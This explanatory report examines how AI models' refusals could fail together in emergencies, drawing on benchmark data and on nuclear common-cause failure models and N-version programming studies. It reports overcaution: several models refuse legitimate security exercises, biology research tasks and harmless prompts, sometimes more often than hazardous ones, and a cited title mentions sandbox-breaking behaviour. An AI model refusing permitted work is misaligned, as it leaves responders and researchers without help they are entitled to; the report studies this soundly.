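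The models that failed Hugging Face, or close relatives of them, will investigate an attack through its logs. But the agents in this test used a search tool to find specific answers in a dataset that has been public for years, while Hugging Face needed unfamiliar attack code explained. Both jobs are called log analysis, so a defender who has tested a model only on the first may be surprised by how it handles the second.

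### Newer models and security work

Kassianik and colleagues also gave the models 39 hacking exercises, again three times each. The table shows how many runs involved a refusal.

| Model | Hacking exercises (of 117 runs) | Log investigation (of 93 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |
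| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The exercises in the first column are practice problems in a sealed environment, as legitimate as the students' competition, and they include forensics and reverse engineering, which incident responders also do. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably still intended many of the refusals, since the exercises call for working attacks. Fable 5 refused every run before taking a step. OpenAI's identity check may have made a large difference, because Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after the testers' account passed it, though the authors caution that other things may have changed between the two runs.

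The difference between the columns is much larger than any in the competition data. These refusals would rarely hinder a team that needs a model to search its logs, but they could make the model useless to a team that needs to reproduce an attacker's exploit. Newer models also don't necessarily refuse less often. In the table, Opus 4.8 refused 5 of the exercise runs, and the more capable Fable 5 refused them all.

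The providers' own reports contain fewer usable numbers. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal on harmless requests of any recent model. Every user can also use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but such searches are still blocked in compiled programs. This helps a team checking its own code more than a team that has only the compiled program.

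Fable 5.1 has the same permission for source code, but Anthropic expects its safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. That test doesn't measure how often Fable's stricter safeguards will block its customers.

The trend since then is towards fewer blocks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The effect in an emergency depends on which kinds of request are now blocked less often. If an earlier model had refused 60 of 100 requests to explain attack code, and refusals fell by 55% for every kind of request, 27 would remain.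 More would remain if the reduction were mostly in routine programming.

### Outbreaks, chemical releases and urgent medicine

Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate from a real outbreak, chemical release or medical emergency. Researchers have measured refusals in these fields only under calm conditions, and mostly in biology.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the work that an outbreak would demand. They adapted 61 legitimate tasks from published research and wrote 46 others that concealed a biological hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

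Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model began to reason. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. The authors think the filters react to surface wording. In one legitimate task, the user asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a researcher developing antivenom might, and the word "toxin" alone could trigger a block. In one hazardous task, the user asks in ordinary language for help producing a protein described in an attached file, and only someone who examines the file will discover that the protein is toxic.

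The excess of refusals on legitimate tasks grew with the biosafety level (the grade of containment the work requires) from level 1 to level 3. This is a bad sign for outbreaks, because a dangerous new pathogen would require more laboratory work at the higher levels. But the authors do not claim that an ideal model would accept all 61 tasks, since some of the methods could also help someone do harm.

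Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found far fewer wrongful refusals. They put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models, most of which answered more than 98% of them. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%, and their refusals were concentrated on questions close to dangerous subjects. The two studies are compatible because a single question contains much less that could trigger a filter than a long task with data files, where a refusal at any step can end the job.

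A laboratory in an outbreak might also need answers that Marshall and colleagues think the general public should not get. Another part of their test covers research with both medical and harmful uses, including ways to measure how much of a pathogen is present. They count refusing these requests as correct and recommend giving verified researchers access. The same refusal would be wrongful for a public health laboratory that needs the measurement but has no verified account. Anthropic drew a similar line when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

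Such a laboratory could test its usual questions in advance, but the results might go out of date. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models a few weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15. Their answers to the harmless questions had barely changed.

For chemical releases, the available test measures accuracy instead of refusals. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested six models on the kind of question that emergency crews face, such as how to protect the public after a chlorine leak near a populated area. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.7% on its recommendations. At that level of accuracy, a wrong answer would be a greater danger to a crew than a refusal.

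Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu but none in English, so an English-only trial would have missed these refusals. Questions about overdoses and poisons would be a harder test, because a doctor may urgently need the answer to a question that a poisoner could also ask.

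These rates also depend on a narrow definition of refusal, since *HealMed* counts one only when the model explicitly declines and gives no useful information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and professionals experience refusals in mental health support, uses a broader definition that includes changing the subject. If a model changed the subject when a person in distress asked for help, only the broader definition would count that as a refusal.

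## Nuclear power plants: how common-cause failure came to be modelled

Researchers have almost no data on how refusal layers behave in real emergencies. Nuclear engineers had a similar shortage of data in the 1970s. They could test a single pump or generator every month, but plants seldom lost several at once, and monthly tests did not reproduce the events that caused the worst losses. The engineers developed a method that used a small number of recorded events to estimate how often backups fail together. This section describes two accidents, one that happened while that work was starting and one that happened long after the method had become standard.

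### The cable fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables. The flame ignited a temporary polyurethane foam seal, and the fire spread along the cables, according to *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

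The fire started in the cable spreading room, directly below the control room. Cables for the safety equipment of both reactors, Units 1 and 2, converged there. The plant had two sets of this equipment, so one could take over if the other failed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both sets failed and that lights on the control panels gave false readings. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and Unit 2 lost most of them. Lochbaum (2016) concludes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers".

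A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, so the operators still had to get water to it. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure in Unit 1 until a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency system, could push water in. The water above the fuel had dropped from about 16 feet to about 4. The relief valves later failed closed, according to the NRC's reconstruction, which cut off this supply too until workers repaired them. Normal shutdown cooling resumed the next morning, and the fuel was not damaged.

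The coupling factor was location, because the fire burned the cables that controlled both sets of pumps. It would have disabled both sets even if the pumps had come from different manufacturers. In February 1974, American regulators had issued guidance on keeping electrical systems physically independent, but Browns Ferry had received its construction permit in 1966. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the report of the NRC's review group, acknowledge that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. Rules that took effect in 1981 gave older plants several ways to protect redundant cables from a single fire. For example, a plant could put a three-hour fire barrier between them, or keep them 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

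### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, the three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that every unit except Unit 6 lost all AC power.

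The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, two each for Units 1 to 5 and three for Unit 6. One of Unit 4's was down for maintenance. The other 12 were available when the tsunami arrived, and the plant lost 11 of them.

The surviving generator, known as 6B, differed from most of the others in both cooling and location. Nine of the 12 were cooled by seawater from pumps on the shore. The tsunami knocked out those pumps, so the nine would have overheated even if they had stayed dry. 6B was cooled by air. It also stood on ground about three metres higher than Units 1 to 4, in a separate building shown on a site plan published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.

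Two other generators, 2B and 4B, were also air-cooled, and the water did not reach them. But it flooded their switchboards in the basement below, so they could not deliver power. 6B's switchboard stayed dry. The plant's engineers had removed one coupling factor, the seawater supply, from all three generators, but two still had switchboards in a place that could flood. Workers later used 6B to power Unit 5 as well as Unit 6, and both reactors cooled down safely.

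Failures that happen close together don't always have the same cause. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament doubted that the tsunami had caused every loss of emergency power at Unit 1. TEPCO responded by comparing the flood's progress with the time each power supply failed. It considered three ways water could have stopped the supply: a switchboard fault, a protective relay that locked the generator out, or a problem in the generator's controls.

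According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, the plant's backup batteries were designed to last up to eight hours while workers restored other power, but restoring it took nine days. The flood had also disabled batteries at some units. Three reactor cores overheated and were damaged.

In both accidents, the event that made the safeguards necessary also disabled them. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, so the plant needed its generators, but it also caused the tsunami that flooded them. A generator's record in monthly tests would have been a poor guide to whether it would work that afternoon.

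### The beta factor

The NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full risk assessment of American nuclear plants, seven months after the Browns Ferry fire. Its analysts knew that redundant components could fail together but often had no data on how frequently they did. If each of two components fails with probability Q when needed, both fail with probability Q² if their failures are independent and Q if every failure is shared. For some pairs, the analysts used the geometric mean of these two extremes, which for Q = 0.01 is √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001. This was a reasonable stopgap, but it gave the same estimate for two generators in one basement as for two generators on separate hills.

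Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a quantity that engineers could estimate from experience instead. This was the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner. It divides Q into two parts:

- failures that the two components share, with probability βQ
- failures of one component alone, with probability (1 − β)Q

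The plant loses both components if a shared failure happens or if each component happens to fail alone. The probability of losing both is therefore about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose that each component fails once in 100 demands, so Q = 0.01, and that a tenth of those failures are shared, so β = 0.1. Then the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about 0.00108. Independent components would both fail with probability 0.0001, so the shared causes make a double failure about eleven times as likely. They account for more than nine-tenths of the total.

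Adding a third component of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared failures disable all three, the probability that every component fails drops only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100, whereas with independent failures it would drop from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Adding more copies can't bring the probability below βQ.

Making each component more reliable helps less when the components can fail from a shared cause. If Q falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and β stays at 0.1, the chance of a double failure falls by a factor of about ten, compared with a factor of 100 if failures were independent. Shared causes therefore matter more as components become more reliable.

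### The Greek letter and alpha-factor models

The beta factor is too crude for groups of more than two components, because it assumes that any shared cause disables the whole group. Debris might block only two of four cooling pumps, for example. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. β is now the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with at least one other, and γ is the fraction of those shared failures that involve at least two others. A group of four needs a third parameter, δ, for the failures that spread to all four.

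For three components, the probability that one shared cause disables all of them is βγQ. If Q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the probability is 0.0005, half the 0.001 given by the beta-factor model, which is the special case in which γ = 1.

The alpha-factor model describes the same thing in a form that is easier to estimate from records. A plant's records list events, and one event may involve several failed components. Each alpha factor, αₖ, is the fraction of all failure events in which exactly k components failed:

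αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of events with k failures and m is the size of the group. Suppose that the records for pairs of pumps contain 95 events in which one pump failed and 5 in which both did. Then α₂ = 5/100 = 0.05. But those 100 events involved 105 pump failures, and 10 of the 105 were shared, so β = 10/105, or about 0.095. An analyst who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of almost two.

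Both models are more than 30 years old, and American risk assessments still mostly use one or the other, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the paper gives an α₂ of 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 involves both pumps of a pair. That corresponds to a β of roughly 0.02 if plants test both pumps at the same time. With Q = 0.01, a double failure would then be about three times as likely as if the pumps failed independently, a much smaller increase than in the textbook example.

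### Where the numbers come from

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause events for the NRC. Many of the events are ambiguous, so analysts have to judge how to count them. If one generator failed and its partner ran badly, an analyst might count the event as half a single failure and half a double failure.

The analysts then combine the counts with a prior, an estimate based on a broader set of equipment. Suppose the prior is equivalent to 100 earlier failure events, 2 of them double failures, and a particular type of pump has had 50 failure events, none of them double. The combined estimate is 2/150, or about 1.3%. Without the prior, the estimate would be zero, which is too low because two similar pumps can fail together.

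A prior can mislead if it combines types of equipment that behave differently from one another. Ma and colleagues found that a prior based only on strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, had alpha factors two to three times higher than those of the general prior. For pumps and generators, the alpha factors were 40–70% lower. Those for strainers are probably higher because the same debris can reach every strainer on a water supply.

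As plants become safer, they produce less data on common-cause failures. American plants had 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and only 13 in 2017–2020. Only 69 of the 405 events between 1997 and 2020 were complete failures of a group. The NRC's estimates use a rolling 15-year window, and Ma and colleagues warn that the estimates may need a new method as events become rarer.

Countries have dealt with the shortage partly by pooling their records in the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). The exchange is run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* explains that no single country has enough experience to cover every way that components fail together. The database contained 224 common-cause events involving emergency diesel generators from 1977 to 2012,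 according to NEA's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators*. Members also study the worst cases separately. NEA's *Workshop on the Collection and Analysis of Emergency Diesel Generator Common-Cause Failures* covers only events in which analysts classified no generator in the group as working.

Engineers outside the nuclear industry often have no such database. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, offers a checklist instead. The designer earns points for defences such as separating the channels, using different technologies and training the maintenance staff, and the total determines β. It ranges from about 0.5% to 5% for logic electronics and from about 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. The checklist rewards the right precautions, but its β values are based on expert judgement of how much each one helps, and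 the designer may never have observed a double failure.

### Emergencies and average values

An average beta or alpha factor can be too low for an emergency. The pump figure of 0.0107 covers every cause of failure. Ma and colleagues also describe a causal alpha-factor model, which calculates a separate value for each group of causes. For the same pumps, α₂ was 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes, which include fire, debris and extreme temperatures. A pump failure caused by the environment is therefore about three times as likely as the average pump failure to involve a second pump. For some other types of equipment and failure, the environmental figure was up to 16 times the general one.

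The overall figure is the average of the figures for each cause, weighted by each cause's share of all failures. Environmental failures can be a small share of failures in normal operation but nearly all of them in a flood. For the same reason, an AI's refusal rate can be low on average but high in a crisis.

Even the environmental figure would have been useless for predicting what happened at Fukushima, because the chance of losing the switchboards was close to 100% once the water rose above them. Engineers usually deal with major fires and floods by tracing what each one would reach, such as the cables running through a room or the switchboards below a given water level. They use alpha and beta factors mainly for shared causes that they can't trace individually, such as a batch of faulty parts or a mistake in a maintenance manual.

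Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems. They call a failure internal when redundant copies of a program fail together, and external when one digital fault disables equipment in several different systems. For external common-cause failures, they want analysts to map the connections explicitly instead of estimating a factor.

### The standard defences

Each of the usual defences against common-cause failure works on a particular coupling factor and leaves others in place.

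| Defence | Coupling factor it cuts | What can still disable both components |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Shared location | The same faulty part in each |
| Diversity | Shared design, supplier or working principle | A fire or flood that reaches both |
| Staggered testing | Tests and maintenance at the same time | A fault that the test can't detect |
| Different staff | One person's or team's mistakes | An error in the manual that both teams follow |

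Browns Ferry is now an example of separation. The plant has eight diesel generators, four on each side of the reactor building. A fire analysis in the NRC's records concludes that at least four would remain available wherever a fire broke out, because no single fire could reach the cables of both sets. The analysis covers only fire, so it does not rule out losing all eight to another cause, such as contaminated fuel.

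Diversity usually costs more, because the plant needs two kinds of spare parts and staff who understand both machines. It also protects only against causes that affect the property in which the components differ, as generators 2B and 4B showed at Fukushima.

Staggered testing shortens the time a shared fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a plant tests each of two generators every four weeks. If it tests both on the same day, a fault that appears in both the next morning can go undetected for almost four weeks. If the tests are two weeks apart, the plant finds the first faulty generator within two weeks and can check the other immediately. Staggering also makes a technician who has misunderstood a procedure less likely to make the same mistake on both machines in one afternoon.

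Using different staff for each component addresses that risk more directly. When the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began in 1979, valves on both lines of the backup feedwater system were closed. Staff had probably left them that way after a test two days earlier. A second person working separately on the second line might have left it open, unless the written procedure was at fault.

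### What carries over to refusal layers

For AI users, the most useful part of the method is grouping components by what they share, which needs no arithmetic. According to an NRC report, components in a group usually share features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A security team could list similar features for its AI services: who trained each model, whose classifiers screen its traffic, which account pays for it and which network it runs on. At Hugging Face, such a list would have put Claude Opus and Claude Fable in one group and GLM-5.2 in another.

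The distinction between internal and external failures also applies to AI tools. Two models that refuse the same request because they follow the same policy fail internally, like redundant copies of a program. A suspended account is an external failure because it may cut off the team's log analysis, coding assistant and alert triage at once, even though they do different jobs. The team can find that dependency by checking which tools use the account, without estimating anything.

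The floor in the beta-factor formula also applies to AI services. A third service that refuses the same requests as the first two adds almost no protection, however reliable it is otherwise.

The numerical estimates are harder to transfer, because a refusal depends on the content of the request. A pump that fails to start once in 100 attempts will probably start next time, but a model that has refused to explain a piece of attack code will often refuse again, and another model may refuse too. Q and β therefore depend on the requests as well as the services.

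The causal alpha-factor model suggests a partial remedy, which is to estimate β separately for each kind of request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second service also refuses 90% of the requests about live attack code that the first one refuses, but only 10% of the other requests that the first one refuses. In a normal week, a tenth of the first service's refusals concern attack code, so

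β = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

During an attack nine-tenths of them do, so

β = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The second service would answer about four in five of the requests the first refused in the normal week, but fewer than one in five during the attack, although neither service had changed.

Nobody has published the data needed to replace these invented numbers with real ones for a crisis. The NRC has decades of event records from plants, while AI users have a few accounts like Hugging Face's. The student competition doesn't provide this data either, because the three models may have received different requests, so nobody can tell how often a second model would have refused a request that the first one refused.

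AI users can test for common-cause failure, whereas nuclear engineers can't flood a plant to see which generators keep working. A security team can send the same 200 realistic requests to two services in an afternoon. If the first refuses 40 and the second refuses 24 of those, the second would have answered the other 16. This test gives a direct estimate of β for that set of requests.

A measured β may be out of date within months. The NRC can use 15 years of data because pumps change slowly and plants know when they replace one. AI providers can change a model or its classifiers without telling customers. Marshall and colleagues saw some models' refusal rates on risky biology questions change sharply within weeks. β could also rise if one provider copied a competitor's policy, even if the competitor's service stayed the same.

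Unlike a tsunami, an attacker can look for weak points. They can test the commercial models in advance, find out what they all refuse to analyse, and include that kind of material in the attack. They can also strike when the defenders are least able to set up an alternative. A β measured on past attacks would then be too low, perhaps by a great deal.

To protect nuclear plants against sabotage, the NRC specifies the kind of attacking force that a plant must be able to resist, rather than relying on failure statistics. The plant then plans its security around that force. A security team could similarly assume that every hosted model will refuse, and check how much of its emergency plan would still work.

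## Whether a second AI model fails independently of the first

A second AI service helps in an emergency only if it answers requests that the first one refuses. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee this, even though separate teams built them. Software engineers once expected programs written by separate teams to fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The high reliability promised for this method depends on the versions failing independently.

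### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The specification described a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted 28th program.

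Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average.

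Several programmers made the same mistakes in handling some of the inputs. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When the researchers asked the student programmers which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

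Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment. They argued that it measured casual classroom work, that the programs were tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages. The researchers there removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

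In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that the UCLA study had counted the wrong thing, because it did not report how often programs failed on the same input. A backup is useless when it fails on the same input as the original, even if the two contain different faults. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their own 27 programs, which failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they concede that the earlier team may have picked difficult inputs on purpose.

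The best answer to the critics is that a NASA-led group, which included one of them, got the same result. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* used the same kind of data, from 20 programs written at four universities, and according to Knight and Leveson it also rejected independence.

The critics were right that the programs were small, at no more than about 1,000 lines each. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs, and they had never claimed that extra versions were useless. On average, a majority vote among three of their programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, notes that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single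 programs.

One of the disputes bears directly on refusals. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a group of programs fails only if a majority give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a program which gives no output has failed too, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Their definition suits incident response, because two refusals leave the responder without an analysis even if the models refused for different reasons.

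### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their programs fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals

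E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the average failure rate squared, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

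Requests to AI models vary in difficulty in the same sense, because models are more likely to refuse some than others. Suppose two models each have the refusal rates from the earlier crisis example. Each refuses 60% of legitimate requests from people in a crisis, which make up 1% of all legitimate requests, and 1% of the rest, which are routine.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Each model refuses | Both models refuse |
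|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 1% | 60% | 36% |
| Routine | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 1.59% | 0.37% |

Independence predicts that both models will refuse a request with probability 0.0159² = 0.00025. The true probability is

0.01 × 0.6² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0036 + 0.0001 = 0.0037,

which is about fifteen times higher. A buyer who knew only the average rates would expect both models to refuse one request in 4,000. They would actually refuse one in 270, and 97% of those would come from people in a crisis. For someone in the crisis, the probability that both models refuse is 0.36.

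Even that figure may be too low, because the example assumes that the two models refuse independently within each kind of request. But crisis requests also vary. Suppose that half of them contain live attack code, and that each model refuses 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Each model still refuses 60% of crisis requests, but both refuse (0.9² + 0.3²)/2, or 45%. If the two models refused exactly the same requests, both would refuse 60%, and adding the second model would not help.

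In this model, the joint refusal rate is the product of the two individual rates, so making both AIs less strict in a crisis has a large effect. If each refused 30% of crisis requests instead of 60%, the share refused by both would fall from 36% to 9%.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for a team using method A may be easy for a team using method B. Each method therefore has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail is

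E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance means the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all crisis requests concern malicious software and half concern a dangerous pathogen. Service A refuses 90% of the software requests and 30% of the pathogen requests, and service B does the reverse. Each refuses 60% of crisis requests, as before. If the services refuse independently within each type of request, both refuse 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of crisis requests. This is less than the 36% expected if they refused independently across all crisis requests.

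Over all traffic the covariance is still positive, because both services refuse crisis requests far more often than routine ones. About 0.28% of all requests would be refused by both services, eleven times the share expected if they failed independently. The pair is also less useful to an organisation that expects only one kind of crisis. For a company worried about ransomware, service B alone would refuse 30% of its requests, and adding service A would lower that only to 27%. The company would do better to look for a service that answers questions about malicious software than for one that simply differs from B.

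In their review, Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive for programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment. It was negative for programs from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one". They still think that different methods will usually do better than the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts, because two teams seldom find exactly the same things difficult.

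They also warn against choosing a backup only because it is different. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one program from each method can fail more often than a pair made with A alone. Similarly, a backup AI model that answers every request but can't read attack code well would reduce the joint refusal rate to zero, but the responder would still not have a correct analysis.

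### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have studied language models' wrong answers much more than their shared refusals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions. In the set of 71, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the wrong answers. In the set of 349, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

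After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by 2.2 percentage points in the smaller set and 6.6 in the larger one. Accuracy had a stronger effect in the smaller set, where more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer. Kim and colleagues report that this study also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

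A backup model doesn't help when both models fail on the same question, even if their wrong answers differ. Chen (2026) measured these shared failures directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but Chen found a similar excess with other statistical models.

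The excess suggests that some problems are beyond every model, and adding models can't bring the failure rate below the share of such problems. The same could happen with refusals. If ten services each refuse 60% of crisis requests, independently within the crisis, all ten will refuse the same request only 0.6% of the time. But if 10% of crisis requests break a rule that every provider shares, at least 10% will get no answer, however many services the team pays for.

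Chen also proves that knowing how often each pair of services fails together is not enough to work out how often the whole group does. Suppose that three services each refuse two out of four requests, and that every pair shares exactly one refused request. If all three pairs share the same one, no service answers it. If each pair shares a different one, every request gets an answer from at least one service. A team with three services therefore has to send its test requests to all three and count the ones that none of them answers.

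Refusals are easier to deal with than wrong answers in one way, because they are easier to recognize. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right. Chen tried programs that choose a model for each question, but they did barely better than always using the best single model, because the wording of a question showed little about which model would get it right.

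A responder can spot a refusal without a vote among services, so if the first service declines, the responder can send the request to the next one and use its answer. A team can therefore get nearly all the benefit that its mix of services allows, as long as its software recognises refusals and someone checks the answers.

### Direct measurements of overlap in refusals

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures most directly how much refusals by different companies' models overlap. The researchers wrote harmless prompts that look harmful and tested models on about 1,100 of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. So after a refusal, switching from GPT-4.5 to Claude would have got the user an answer about 33% of the time, and switching from Claude to GPT-4.5 about 23% of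 the time.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance because both models refused so many prompts. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of them. Together with the two overlap figures, this implies that Claude refused at least 43%. If the models had refused independently, Claude would still have refused at least 43% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused.

The prompts also differ from crisis requests, so the 67% and 77% are not estimates for a real attack. Only two of the 44 categories concern hacking or malicious software, while others cover subjects such as insults and financial advice. The collection includes only prompts that at least one of four other models had refused, which leaves out ordinary requests. This makes it a little more like a crisis, in which most requests look suspicious.

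The chance that a second model refuses the same prompt depends on which model refused first. Zhang and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3, a more permissive model, refused a prompt, other models usually refused it too. A strict model is therefore a poor backup for a permissive one, though the reverse order can work well. Another DeepSeek model, R1, complied with 87.5% of the prompts. Even if GPT-4.5 also refused every prompt that R1 refused, R1 would have answered at least three-quarters of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused.

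In biology, models from different companies can differ even more. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on harmless research prompts and found that refusal rates depended mainly on the provider. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the prompts and three other Anthropic models refused about a third each, while the median for other American companies' models was 1.7%. If all the models faced the same prompts, a model with that median rate refused at most about 2% of the prompts that Opus 4.7 refused. Such a model would have been an excellent backup for this kind of work.

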